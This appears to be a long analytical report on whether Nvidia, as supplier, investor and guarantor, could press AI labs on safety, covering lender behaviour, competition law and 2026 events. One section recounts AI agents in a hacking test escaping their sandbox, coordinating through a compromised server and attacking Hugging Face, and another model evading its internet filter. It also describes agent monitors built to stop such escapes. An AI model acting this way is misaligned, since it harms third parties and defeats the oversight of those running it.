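Relative to sales, Nvidia's promises are at least as large as Lucent's were, but Nvidia is much better able to pay. Lucent had to borrow to get through the year. At its October rate, Nvidia would earn $150 billion in about seven months, and it had enough spare cash to spend $61.2 billion on its own shares in nine months.

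Nvidia's customers are also financially stronger on average. Large cloud companies, which have other sources of income, account for just over half of its sales. The customers most like Winstar are neoclouds and labs.

It is harder to compare how much of each company's sales depended on its own financing. Lucent's $5.7 billion was about a quarter of its annual revenue at the late-2000 rate, but customers would not have spent it all in one year. Nvidia's share purchases could have paid for at most a fifth of its sales in the nine months to October. Neither figure includes sales that a guarantee made possible.

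Nvidia's exposure is more concentrated than Lucent's. OpenAI accounts for almost nine-tenths of Nvidia's guarantees, while Winstar could borrow less than a fifth of Lucent's total. If OpenAI failed, Nvidia could not count on its other guarantees to offset the loss.

Lucent was also struggling to meet its sales targets, which gave it a motive to push customers to buy more than they needed. Nvidia lacked that motive in late 2026 because it had more orders than it could fill, but it might be tempted to do the same if demand for AI chips fell.

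### Evidence that lenders go easy on weak borrowers

Banks may also support customers they should let fail. In *Unnatural Selection* (2003), Peek and Rosengren studied this in Japan, where share and property prices had collapsed and many companies could not repay their loans.

Banks were suspected of "evergreening" loans, an example of the soft budget constraint. A bank evergreens a loan when it lends a company more money to pay the interest on its old loans. Suppose a company owes a bank $100 million and cannot pay $3 million in interest. If the bank lends it the $3 million, the company stays up to date on its payments, and the bank does not have to report a bad loan.

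Peek and Rosengren used records of loans from individual lenders to companies on the Tokyo stock exchange between 1993 and 1999. Their main sample had 96,565 observations, each covering one bank and one company in one year. They used a logit model to estimate the odds that a company got a larger loan, accounting for differences in size, industry, sales growth and access to bonds.

Weaker companies were more likely to get extra credit. The pattern was strongest when the lender was the company's main bank, the bank that monitors it and organises help in a crisis. Many companies also belonged to a keiretsu, a group of firms linked by shareholdings and business ties.

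The table converts their estimates into changes in odds. It compares two otherwise similar companies, one with a return on assets (profit as a percentage of assets) three percentage points lower than the other's.

| Lender | How much higher the weaker company's odds of a larger loan were |
|---|---|
| Main bank outside the company's keiretsu | 34% |
| Main bank in the same keiretsu | 31% |
| Other bank in the same keiretsu | 25% |
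| Other bank outside the keiretsu | 20% |
| Insurer or other nonbank lender in the same keiretsu | 21% |
| Government-controlled bank | 14% |
| Nonbank lender outside the keiretsu | 5%, too small to distinguish from chance |

If the stronger company had a 25% chance of getting a larger loan from its main bank, 34% higher odds would give the weaker company a chance of about 31%.

Companies in trouble may ask for more credit, which would explain part of the pattern. But they could also have asked nonbank lenders outside the keiretsu, which did not clearly favour them. Between 1996 and 1998, the share prices of companies that got larger loans from their main banks did about 3% worse over the following year than those of comparable companies, so the banks do not seem to have used inside knowledge to pick companies that were about to recover.

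Nvidia's ties to OpenAI resemble a main bank's ties to a borrower, since Nvidia is OpenAI's supplier, shareholder and guarantor. But share ownership alone does not explain the Japanese results. Banks were less likely to increase lending to a company when other members of its keiretsu owned more of it. Peek and Rosengren suggest that those members may have helped the company in other ways, such as by letting it pay its bills later.

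Japanese banks also kept lending to troubled companies, a practice called evergreening, for reasons that don't apply to Nvidia. The government pressed them to keep companies in business, and regulators required them to hold a minimum amount of capital. In the published version of the study, Peek and Rosengren (2005) found more evergreening among banks close to that minimum, which had the most to fear from reporting losses.

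In *Comment on Peek and Rosengren (2005)*, Inoue, Nakashima and Takahashi (2016) recalculated the effects from the same data, because the original estimates could not be read directly as changes in probability. They found that banks with plenty of capital also favoured weaker companies, though less strongly. This suggests that financial strength was not enough to prevent the practice, so Nvidia's high profits do not guarantee that it would be strict with a failing customer.

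### Evidence that lenders intervene

*Creditor Control Rights and Resource Allocation Within Firms* (2026) explains that when a borrower breaks a covenant, its lenders can demand repayment, which puts them in a strong position to influence the company. They can offer to waive the breach if the company changes its plans.

Nini, Smith and Sufi (2012), in *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value*, examined the filings of all US nonfinancial companies from 1996 to 2008 and found that between 10% and 20% reported breaking a financial covenant in any given year. Immediately afterwards, these companies cut investment, acquisitions, debt and payments to shareholders, and more of them replaced their chief executives. In an earlier draft, Nini and colleagues also found that more of these companies restructured and hired turnaround specialists.

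A company in trouble might have made these changes anyway. Chava and Roberts (2008) separated the effect of the breach from that of the trouble by comparing companies just above and just below a covenant's limit. If a company must keep its net worth above $1 billion, it is in much the same condition at $0.95 billion as at $1.05 billion, but the lender gains new rights only at the lower figure. A sudden difference in investment at the limit is therefore probably due to the breach.

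They found that quarterly capital spending fell by about 1% of the company's capital, or 13% from its level before the breach. Roberts and Sufi (2009) found that net new borrowing fell by more than 0.7% of total assets in the quarter after a breach and stayed lower for over two years.

Lenders may also influence who runs the company. *Creditor Control Rights and Board Independence* found that breaches led to changes among independent directors, especially at companies that kept their chief executives.

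Shareholders often benefit from this pressure. Nini and colleagues found that companies' operating results and share prices improved after a breach, even though lenders had imposed stricter terms. A chipmaker with a stake in a lab might therefore gain from making the lab more disciplined. But this finding is an average for ordinary companies, and the improvement was financial.

The American and Japanese findings are compatible, because a lender can keep a company in business while demanding changes. Peek and Rosengren note that Japanese main banks could replace a troubled company's managers and directors. The American studies provide stronger evidence for the effect of contractual triggers, because they compare companies in similar condition with and without a breach.

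A bank usually makes its loan safer by making the borrower cut investment, but a chipmaker such as Nvidia that did this to a lab might sell it fewer chips. Lucent faced the same conflict, and it pushed Winstar to spend more.

### Is a safety failure like a risk to repayment?

Financiers often intervene to protect their money when an event specified in the contract allows it. Whether they would do the same after a safety failure depends partly on whether it threatens the customer's income.

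Suppose a government orders a lab to withdraw a model that brings in 40% of its revenue. The lab may then struggle to pay its rent, so a company that guaranteed the rent has the same reason to act as a lender whose borrower is losing money. An ordinary covenant on the lab's revenue could give the guarantor the right to act, even if the contract did not mention safety.

If thieves instead copied a model's weights and used them to attack hospitals, the lab's customers might keep paying. The guarantor would then gain no new rights under a financial covenant and would have little financial reason to use a separate safety trigger.

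Lenders can also get earlier warning of financial trouble than of a serious accident. They can set a financial limit well above the point at which a company runs out of money and use its regular accounts to see when it is getting close, which gives them time to act before they lose anything. A lab may look financially healthy until the day of a serious accident, and no single figure in its accounts measures how dangerous its models are. A financier would need earlier signs, such as failed safety tests, and someone would have to report them.

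The changes lenders usually demand might not improve safety either. Lower investment could slow the development of a dangerous model, but a lab that had to save money quickly might also cut safety testing, which brings in no short-term revenue. A new chief executive chosen to restore profits could release products sooner.

A trigger also leaves the financier free to choose when to act. Lucent could have sent its refinancing notice in the autumn of 2000, but it kept quiet while Siemens and the private investors put in money. A chipmaker that learned of a serious safety failure just before a lab's next funding round could have a similar reason to wait, because the new money would make its shares in the lab and its guarantees safer.

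## What can a minority investor require of an AI lab?

A minority investor can require only what the law and its contracts allow. Its shares usually let it ask questions and offer advice, but not decide how a lab trains, tests or releases its models. Stronger powers tend to come from other contracts, such as those for supplying chips or computing. A chipmaker that also supplies a lab or guarantees its rent may therefore be able to demand more than another shareholder with the same stake. Lucent, for example, gained power over Winstar without owning any of it.

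### The rights an investor can hold

Suppose a lab plans to train a new model in March, test it for dangerous abilities in August and release it in September. A chipmaker with 3% of the shares fears that the lab is rushing. The table lists an investor's possible rights from weakest to strongest.

| Right | What the chipmaker would learn | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| **Information**: regular accounts, budgets and forecasts | The cost of the training run, but probably not the test results | Nothing |
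| **Board observer**: a person who attends board meetings without a vote | Whatever the lab's managers tell the board about the tests | Nothing, though the observer could argue for a delay |
| **Board seat** | The same papers as the other directors, and answers to its director's questions | The training run or the release, if enough other directors agree |
| **Veto over listed decisions** | Any plan that needs its approval | Usually a sale of the lab or a new class of shares, and a training run or release only if the list includes them |
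| **Contractual condition** | Whatever the lab has agreed to report, such as test results | The release, until the lab passes an agreed test |
| **Refusal of the next funding round** | What the lab shows investors when it asks for money | Possibly the next training run, but not the September release |

Partners of AI labs have sometimes learned much more than ordinary accounts would show. In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, using internal documents that the FTC had ordered the companies to provide. One cloud company saw weekly revenue trends, and at least one contract required the partners to exchange financial and performance information.

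The documents also described access to model specifications and to the labs' processes for testing and deploying models. At least one partnership let employees work inside the other company, and one company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. The cloud companies wanted this knowledge for their own products, but an engineer inside a lab might also notice if the lab cut a safety test short.

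Some investors have a right to advise the lab as well as to receive information. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found such rights when it reviewed the same partnerships. Its *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) reports that Google may consult and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) describes a similar right for Amazon, which can also raise concerns about such issues. In the example, a chipmaker with this right could urge the lab in August to test for two more months, but the lab could release the model anyway.

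Microsoft gained the right to appoint an observer to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent in December 2023 and gave it up in July 2024. FTC staff noted that Microsoft would still receive information from OpenAI. An observer would probably have told Microsoft little that it didn't already learn as a partner, apart from what OpenAI's directors asked.

A board seat carries one vote, often among many. OpenAI's nonprofit had ten directors by January 2025, so a director chosen by an investor would have needed five allies to win a majority. US company law also requires directors to serve the company and its shareholders as a whole, whoever appointed them. A chipmaker's director could argue that an untested model might ruin the lab, but could not properly vote to delay it just because the delay suited the chipmaker.

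According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Microsoft once had the right to appoint a director to OpenAI's nonprofit but never used it. The companies left that right out of their 2023 agreements.

An investor's vetoes usually protect its money, as Microsoft's generally did at OpenAI, but the investor can also use them to bargain over other things. OpenAI told the CMA that Microsoft had an incentive to use one of its rights over OpenAI's planned restructuring to gain more influence. The CMA redacted the right and what the influence would be over, but it classed the right as a financial protection and thought its possible use was consistent with a high degree of influence. Nvidia could bargain in the same way with its right to approve changes to OpenAI's lease in Ohio.

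Labs have already accepted contractual limits on releases for commercial reasons. The FTC staff found that one lab could not release a new model on its own before launching it on its partner's cloud. Several partnerships also restricted what the lab could share with other cloud companies. A clause that delayed a release until an outside organisation had tested the model would have a similar structure but a different purpose.

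A threat not to invest again works only if the lab needs the money and cannot easily get it elsewhere. The CMA concluded that OpenAI had become less dependent on Microsoft after raising $6.6 billion in October 2024 from investors including Nvidia and SoftBank. Nvidia weakened its own threat in March 2026, when Huang said that its investments in OpenAI and Anthropic were likely to be its last, according to Jacobs, in *Nvidia says its investments in OpenAI and Anthropic are likely its last*. Nvidia could still refuse to guarantee the second half of the Ohio site, which may worry OpenAI more.

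Anthropic's conduct suggests that labs do not defer much to minority investors. Two months after Nvidia committed $10 billion to Anthropic, the lab's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared selling advanced AI chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Jacobs writes that many people took this as a criticism of Nvidia.

### When influence becomes control

UK merger law recognises three levels of control. The lowest is material influence, where an investor can significantly affect a company's commercial policy. The next is de facto control, where it can determine that policy. The highest is a controlling interest, such as a majority of the votes. The CMA looks at how the relationship works in practice, so contracts can matter as much as shares.

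It reached three different results for the partnerships in the FTC report:

| Partnership | The CMA's conclusion | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Microsoft and OpenAI**, March 2025 | Material influence since 2019, but not control | OpenAI depended heavily on Microsoft, but still acted against its interests at times |
| **Google and Anthropic**, November 2024 | No material influence | Google had no votes or board seat, and Anthropic had other suppliers and investors |
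| **Amazon and Anthropic**, September 2024 | No conclusion on influence | Anthropic's UK sales and the companies' combined market share were too small for a review |

Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, but the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found few formal rights attached to that money. Much of Microsoft's influence came from its years as OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing power, which the CMA found let it put significant pressure on OpenAI. In January 2025, OpenAI gained more freedom to use other suppliers, and the CMA treated this as an important reason not to find that Microsoft controlled the lab.

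Microsoft could also influence OpenAI's deals through its rights over OpenAI's technology. In early 2023, OpenAI discussed a collaboration with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. It did not go ahead, but the published decision does not show whether Microsoft blocked it. OpenAI later made a deal with Apple, and Microsoft seems to have been content to allow it.

None of this shows that Microsoft could direct safety work. OpenAI told the CMA that it alone decided which models to develop and how to divide its resources between research, safety and products. The CMA was investigating competition, so it had little reason to check whether Microsoft had ever asked OpenAI to run a safety test or delay a release.

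Google's consultation rights carried less weight partly because other investors had the same or similar rights, and their interests could differ from Google's. The CMA found no evidence that Anthropic deferred to Google in practice. In the Amazon case, it noted that consultation rights could contribute to material influence in some circumstances. It accepted that Microsoft had no material influence over Mistral, but the law firm Weil points out that the decision explained how contracts alone might create such influence.

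Nvidia's position in Ohio partly resembles Microsoft's before 2025, because OpenAI must use Nvidia's technology there and depends on Nvidia's guarantee. The CMA also considers whether a financial arrangement gives a lender more rights than it needs to protect its investment. A safety condition could be such a right, because it would protect people other than the lender. Alone, it would probably not amount to material influence, but it could add to the case for a merger review.

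### Who controls the labs?

At OpenAI and Anthropic, bodies with a public mission hold much of the power that shareholders normally have. This limits investors' ability to make a lab move faster or slow down.

When the CMA made its decision in March 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the strategy and daily management of the business. In October 2025, OpenAI turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors, even though its stake of about 26% was slightly smaller than Microsoft's.

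The attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, announced further conditions at the time. Directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide on safety and security issues. A safety committee of the foundation can require OpenAI to halt a release. Nvidia could therefore take its concerns about a model to that committee, but it has no vote there.

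Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove a set number of directors. Anthropic has said the trust would eventually elect a majority of the board. The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. In 2024, Anthropic told the CMA that, as far as it knew, no trustee had ever worked for Google.

Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of its shareholders could change the powers of its Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' consent. Amazon's and Google's non-voting shares do not count toward that majority, so investors with voting shares could have more influence than the size of their stakes suggests.

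Delaware law also lets shareholders of a public benefit corporation sue if its directors fail to balance profit with the public purpose, provided the shareholders own at least 2% of the shares, alone or together. Nvidia's estimated 3.6% of OpenAI would be enough, and so would 2.6% of Anthropic unless later share sales have reduced it below 2%. Such a lawsuit would be hard to win, because courts protect directors who make an informed and disinterested decision, and it would come too late to stop most releases.

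Elon Musk holds the power at xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. He held well over half of SpaceX's votes before the merger, according to its filings with the US communications regulator. The merger valued the combined company at about $1.25 trillion. If Nvidia invested $2 billion in xAI, as the press reported, it may now own less than 0.2% of the combined company. Nvidia could not use ordinary shareholder votes to stop Musk from training or releasing a model.

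### Missing rights and missing information

If public documents don't mention a right, an investor may still have it. The CMA stated that Microsoft could not appoint a director at OpenAI, so Microsoft did not have that right in March 2025. In the same decision, the CMA mentioned another right that Microsoft held but redacted the description, so outsiders cannot tell what it allows.

| Company and investor | What published documents establish | What remains open |
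|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI**: Microsoft, March 2025 | Typical financial vetoes and no right to appoint a director | The right that the CMA blacked out |
| **OpenAI**: Nvidia | An investor since October 2024, and a guarantor that must approve changes to the Ohio lease | Its rights as a shareholder |
| **Anthropic**: Google, November 2024 | Consultation rights, non-voting shares and no board seat | The topics for consultation, and two other blacked-out items in the CMA's list of rights |
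| **Anthropic**: Amazon, September 2024 | Consultation rights and notes convertible into non-voting shares | The topics for consultation, and one other blacked-out item |
| **Anthropic**: Nvidia | An investment of up to $10 billion | Any votes, vetoes, or information or consultation rights |
| **xAI**: Nvidia | Part of the January 2026 funding round | Any rights beyond its shares, and whether they survived the merger |
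| **CoreWeave**: Nvidia | Shares with one vote each, while the founders hold shares with ten | Any rights in private agreements |
| **Nebius**: Nvidia | A 9.3% holding described as passive, part of it a warrant | Any rights in private agreements |

The regulators' reviews do not cover Nvidia's rights as an investor. The CMA decided the Anthropic cases about a year before Nvidia announced its investment in the company, and the FTC staff studied only cloud companies. Private companies generally do not have to publish their agreements with investors. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* draws on more than 13,000 public documents about AI companies, but acknowledges that such documents omit private deals.

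Nvidia's rights may differ from those of the cloud companies Amazon and Google, which hold non-voting shares in Anthropic. Nothing in the reviews suggests that every large supplier must accept the same terms.

### What a stock-market listing changes

Huang said Nvidia would probably not invest in the labs again because they were going to go public. Jacobs doubts this explanation, because late-stage investors often keep buying shares until a company goes public. High valuations and pressure from regulators may also have mattered.

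An individual investor usually loses influence when a lab lists its shares on a stock exchange. Before the listing, the lab negotiates with a small group of investors and may grant a board seat or veto to get their money. When it lists, most of these rights normally end and the investors' shares become ordinary ones. The lab can then sell shares to thousands of buyers, so one investor's refusal to buy matters less. Founders can keep control through shares with extra votes, as CoreWeave's did.

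Listed companies must disclose more than private ones. If OpenAI or Anthropic listed in the United States, its filings would have to name shareholders with more than 5% and describe important agreements with them. Those disclosures could answer some of the questions in the table, though Nvidia's 3.6% stake in OpenAI might be too small to appear.

Once a lab is listed, private information about safety also becomes riskier for an investor to hold. If the lab told Nvidia that a model had failed a serious test, and the news was likely to affect the share price, Nvidia generally could not sell its shares until the news was public. An investor that wants to trade freely might therefore prefer not to ask about test results.

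Commercial contracts normally continue after a listing, so Nvidia would still have its rights under the Ohio guarantee, and a safety condition in a chip contract would remain in force. A listing also makes it easier for shareholders of a public benefit corporation to sue over how it balances profit and public purpose, because the minimum holding needed to sue falls to 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

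### The legal cost of using influence

US law treats an investor that tries to influence a company more strictly than one that invests only for profit. Asking a lab for a safety test would rarely make a chipmaker lose the more lenient treatment, but making threats or taking board seats could.

Section 7 of the Clayton Act, an American competition law, prohibits share purchases that may substantially reduce competition. It exempts shares bought "solely for investment", provided the investor does not use them to reduce competition. Nvidia might struggle to claim this exemption even if it never raises safety with the labs it invests in. Jacobs reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors that the company's investments focused "very squarely, strategically on expanding and deepening our ecosystem reach".

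If a stake lost the exemption, the government would still have to show likely harm to competition to prove it illegal. It did this in its case against du Pont, which owned 23% of General Motors and supplied it with paint and fabrics. In 1957, the US Supreme Court ruled that the stake broke the law because it had helped du Pont win General Motors' business. Du Pont had bought the shares about forty years earlier, so a supplier cannot assume that an old stake is safe from legal challenge.

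On this reasoning, a regulator would have more cause to question Nvidia's exclusive position in Ohio than a request from Nvidia that OpenAI test its models. A safety request could still cause trouble if it favoured one competitor. If Nvidia delayed OpenAI's release over a failed test but let Anthropic release a similar model, OpenAI could argue that safety was a pretext. A common standard, checked by an outside organisation, would be easier to defend.

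The Clayton Act also requires buyers to notify the government and wait before completing many large purchases of voting shares. Investors who buy no more than 10% of a company are exempt if they do not intend to take part in its basic business decisions. A chipmaker that bought voting shares in a lab while planning to demand slower training could lose this exemption. In 2016, the investment firm ValueAct paid $11 million to settle government claims that it had wrongly relied on the exemption. Nvidia took in more than that every half-hour in the October quarter, so the delay and scrutiny would matter more to it than a fine of that size.

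Section 8 of the Clayton Act bars the same person from serving as a director or officer of two competing companies, with exceptions for companies that compete in only a small part of their business. The ban applies regardless of why a director was appointed, even if it was to improve safety. US authorities also apply the rule to a company that appoints different people to the boards of two competitors, so they would probably object if Nvidia wanted seats at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

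A board seat at just one lab might be acceptable. Nvidia also develops AI models, and *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* includes it among 36 major model providers, but models bring in so little of its revenue that an exception to the ban might apply. Cloud companies and labs have had board links before. FTC staff noted that one person served on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years. The ban probably doesn't apply to observers, because it covers only directors and officers.

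US securities rules apply mainly to listed companies. An investor with more than 5% of a class of voting shares must report its holding, though a passive investor can use a short form. If a passive investor tries to influence control of the company, it must file a longer report explaining its plans within five business days. It cannot vote its shares or buy more until ten days after filing.

Guidance from the SEC's staff in February 2025 distinguished discussion from pressure. A shareholder can generally recommend a policy and explain how its views affect its voting, but it may lose passive status if it says it will vote against directors unless they adopt the policy. Nvidia could probably ask Nebius to report stolen model weights without losing that status. It could lose it by threatening to vote against Nebius's directors, or perhaps to withhold chips. These rules would not apply to Nvidia's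 stake in OpenAI before OpenAI went public, or afterwards if the stake stayed below 5%.

A chipmaker therefore takes on modest legal risk if it puts a safety condition in a supply contract and does not use its votes. The risk rises if it seeks a board seat or combines its shares with a threat to withhold chips. Companies may still avoid asking for safety conditions because their lawyers cannot predict exactly what an authority will allow.

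### Action against Nvidia in 2026

The US Justice Department has asked about Nvidia's investments, but the most specific questions reported are about other deals. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that officials asked how Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, would affect competition. They also asked about Nvidia's other acquisitions, its sales practices and whether it had pressured customers. The broader investigation began under President Biden and may end without a lawsuit.

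Another inquiry concerns Groq, an AI chip company whose technology Nvidia licensed in late 2025. Nvidia also hired Groq's chief executive and many of its engineers, but did not buy the company. The Indian Express' *US regulators are investigating Nvidia’s licensing deal with Groq* reports that the Justice Department is examining whether Nvidia arranged the deal this way to avoid a merger review. The department could fine Nvidia but would probably not undo the deal. Nvidia told The Spokesman-Review that Groq remains a separate and independent business (*Nvidia’s $20 billion Groq deal queried by Warren, Blumenthal*).

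In November, hours after Huang resigned, the news site Semafor reported an antitrust investigation focused on Nvidia but did not explain what it covered, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces DOJ Antitrust Probe As Fallout From Jensen Huang's Exit Widens*. Congress has not concentrated on the stakes either. Dayen (2026) writes in *Will Democrats Broaden the Nvidia Probe?* that Nvidia's business model was not the focus when Huang testified behind closed doors, and argues that Democrats could change that.

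None of these reports describes a legal challenge to Nvidia's minority stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. But the question of whether Nvidia pressures its customers could discourage it from making new demands of any kind. If it threatened to withhold chips from a lab over safety, investigators would have another example of its power over customers, and Nvidia would have to persuade them that safety was the real reason.

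## What did Nvidia do when labs it partly owned had safety failures?

Nvidia kept doing business with xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic after each of them had a safety failure. No public document shows that it asked any of the three to change how it trains, tests or releases models. Jensen Huang was Nvidia's chief executive during all three cases, and the company announced his resignation on November 12, 2026. He talked about AI security failures mostly as engineering problems that better tools could solve, and Nvidia sells some of those tools.

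### xAI and the Grok images

Around New Year 2026, people used xAI's chatbot, Grok, to turn ordinary photographs of women and some children into sexualised images, which spread on Musk's social network, X. Nvidia's dealings with xAI, most of which Observer lists, ran as follows:

- **2024:** Nvidia joins a $6 billion funding round for xAI.
- **October 2025:** Huang tells CNBC that his only regret is not having given Musk more money.
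- **Late December 2025 and January 2026:** The images spread, and regulators in several countries respond.
- **Early January 2026:** xAI announces its $20 billion round, with Nvidia among the investors.
- **February 2026:** SpaceX takes over xAI.

The images were already spreading when xAI announced the round, but Nvidia may have committed to invest before it knew about them. Investors usually commit to a round of this size weeks or months before the announcement, and Huang was already keen to invest in October. Neither company has disclosed when Nvidia signed. If it signed in 2025, it probably could not have withdrawn in January unless the contract allowed it.

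Nvidia could still have criticised xAI in public, but it does not seem to have done so. It had little power over Musk, and xAI was a large potential customer. The two companies are working on a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia. At the prices Nvidia expects in Ohio, equipment for 500 megawatts would bring in roughly $17 billion to $24 billion, about ten times what Nvidia reportedly put into the January round.

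### OpenAI and the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Investing News Network's *Nvidia Acquires Hugging Face for US$12.93B Post-Breach* (2026) describes the attack:

1. OpenAI gave a large number of agents a very difficult hacking test in a sealed computer environment.
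2. The agents found a flaw in a piece of software called Artifactory and turned it into a message board. METR, a research group that investigated the incident, counted 1,206 agents and more than 70,000 messages in a week.
3. They got onto the internet without permission and found Hugging Face login details that someone had left exposed.
4. More than 700 agents joined the attack. They took full control of a Hugging Face server and copied private test data into a public dataset.
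5. OpenAI noticed the unusual activity and locked away the model's weights.

The timeline shows what Nvidia was doing in the same weeks.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| **July 11–13** | Its agents attack Hugging Face | |
| **July 20** | It finds that its agents were probably responsible | |
| **July 27** | | Press reports say it is considering a $250 billion guarantee for OpenAI |
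| **August 17** | | It signs guarantees of up to $105 billion |
| **August 18** | It announces that it has paused some training for two weeks | |
| **August 26** | It publishes its report on the attack, and METR publishes another | |
| **September 3** | | It confirms that it is buying Hugging Face |
| **September 20** | Another model gets around its internet restrictions, and OpenAI then pauses much more of its work | |
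| **September 28** | | It launches safety software for agents, and Huang praises OpenAI |

The attack does not seem to have delayed the guarantee. Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* covered the negotiations two weeks after the attack and mentioned no safety condition. Nvidia was also reportedly considering a separate deal to finance $350 billion of OpenAI's chip purchases. Investors reacted to the financial risk, and the price of insuring Nvidia's bonds against default rose by the most in one day since trading in that insurance picked up the previous November.

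Nvidia signed the guarantees four weeks after OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. If Nvidia had waited nine more days, it could have read both OpenAI's report and METR's before signing. The visible terms of the contract contain no safety condition.

OpenAI most needed something from Nvidia at the time of the signing, though there is a possible innocent explanation for the timing. The two companies had probably been negotiating since before the attack, and the first building in Ohio will not open until 2028, so Nvidia's lawyers may have treated a security failure in July as irrelevant to a 20-year lease.

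### Buying the company that was attacked

Nvidia agreed to pay Hugging Face's shareholders about $11.9 billion and to offer the company's employees up to $1 billion in shares to stay. It announced the deal on September 3, according to Scripps News' *Nvidia to spend billions on Hugging Face* (2026). The companies expect to complete it in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve.

The attack helped bring about the sale. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told CNBC that the company had learned during the incident that it could not depend on other companies' closed models to defend itself. Asianet Newsable's *The OpenAI Agent Breach That Led To Nvidia's $13B Hugging Face Deal* adds that Hugging Face wanted a richer owner that could pay for its defence and growth. Huang promised engineers and money to strengthen Hugging Face's security. He also said developers would not have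 to use Nvidia's chips on the platform.

Nvidia responded to the attack by strengthening Hugging Face, but its published agreement with OpenAI, whose agents carried out the attack, put no new restriction on OpenAI. That response is a reasonable way to protect Hugging Face, but it doesn't protect other companies that escaped agents might attack. The same agents had also broken into an application hosted by Modal, a cloud company.

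The purchase will give Nvidia a stronger financial reason to care about OpenAI's security. If another attack reduced Hugging Face's value by 10%, Nvidia would lose about $1.2 billion. Nvidia would lose that much on its OpenAI shares only if OpenAI's value fell by about $33 billion. In the earlier formula, owning a likely victim raises B, the losses that a supplier avoids through a safety condition.

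If Hugging Face has a legal claim against OpenAI for the damage, Nvidia will be able to pursue or drop it after the deal closes. Nvidia would receive any compensation in full and bear only about 3.6% of the cost through its OpenAI shares, so those figures alone favor pursuing the claim. If Nvidia dropped a strong claim, it would probably be to protect its business with OpenAI.

### Tools that labs may use if they like

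On September 28, Nvidia launched the Open Agent Safety Platform, a set of tools for controlling AI agents. One part, OpenShell, is free software that limits what an agent can access and records what it does. The other part, Sentry, is a design for a separate monitor that runs on its own Nvidia processor, where the agent can't reach it. Nvidia says Sentry can stop an agent within milliseconds if it tries to exceed its limits.

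This responds directly to the July attack, in which agents got past controls that ran in the same software environment as they did. Kobie (2026) headlined her article *Nvidia unveils safety platform that could have stopped Hugging Face attack*. Delangue warned that outsiders still know too little, but said that, as far as he could tell, OpenAI would have caught its agents before Hugging Face did if it had been running the platform. He is not an independent judge, because he had agreed to sell his company to Nvidia three weeks earlier. Neither he nor Nvidia has rerun the attack with the platform in place.

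More than 100 organisations backed the platform, including Anthropic and SpaceXAI, the new name of Musk's AI business, but OpenAI did not sign up. Financiarul's *OpenAI nu a intrat în consorțiul Nvidia cu peste 100 de companii* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told TechCrunch the company supports Nvidia's work, and that the two companies are working together on agent security, including OpenShell.

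Huang was relaxed about OpenAI's absence. He told CNBC that OpenAI could read the code, use any part of it or build its own version, according to Asianet Newsable's *Jensen Huang Calls OpenAI 'One Of The Most Consequential Companies In History'*. In the same interview, he said he had to decide whether OpenAI was a great investment, and that the answer was "absolutely".

He said this about a week after OpenAI's second serious incident of the summer. A research model had found a gap in the filter meant to keep it off the internet and had sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and an employee responded three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the training run for another two and a half hours, according to *Mitten im OpenAI-Chaos*, an article on the German finance site finanzen.net. A monitor that could stop the run automatically might have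 done so much sooner.

Nvidia was in a strong position to insist on such a monitor. The Ohio site will run on Nvidia's technology for at least 20 years, so Sentry could run there too. Nvidia released the platform six weeks after signing the guarantees, but had presumably been developing it for some time.

Nvidia also has a commercial reason to promote the platform. Other companies can adapt OpenShell to their own chips, but Sentry works only on Nvidia's, so a lab that adopts the whole system becomes harder for AMD or Google to win over. This doesn't make the tools less useful. But Nvidia can profit from safety measures that require extra hardware, and it has no similar way to profit from a delayed release.

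### Huang's answer to the calls to slow down

On September 12, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay asking AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could catch up. Altman and Musk supported him in some form. The heads of three labs in which Nvidia had invested were now asking for a slower pace, and Huang disagreed with them in public four times in a month:

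- **September 14:** President Trump telephoned Huang while he was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles and argued against a slowdown. Huang agreed with him. Tiền Phong's *CEO Nvidia bật loa ngoài cho hàng trăm người nghe cuộc gọi* reports that he also said labs could pause their own work if they felt they had lost control of it.
- **September 15:** He told another conference that market forces already keep AI companies in check, so new laws are unnecessary. Companies should "run as fast as you can", he said, but stop and get things right if a product seems out of control, according to Mint's *Huang and Zuckerberg back AI safety without a slowdown*.
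- **September 18:** CBS News broadcast part of an interview in which he said that the United States should go as fast as it could, whatever anyone else did. He added that Nvidia would never deliver anything unsafe (The Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*).
- **October 14:** He told Fortune that AI was "completely in our control" and that people who expect it to end civilisation ought to stop working on it.

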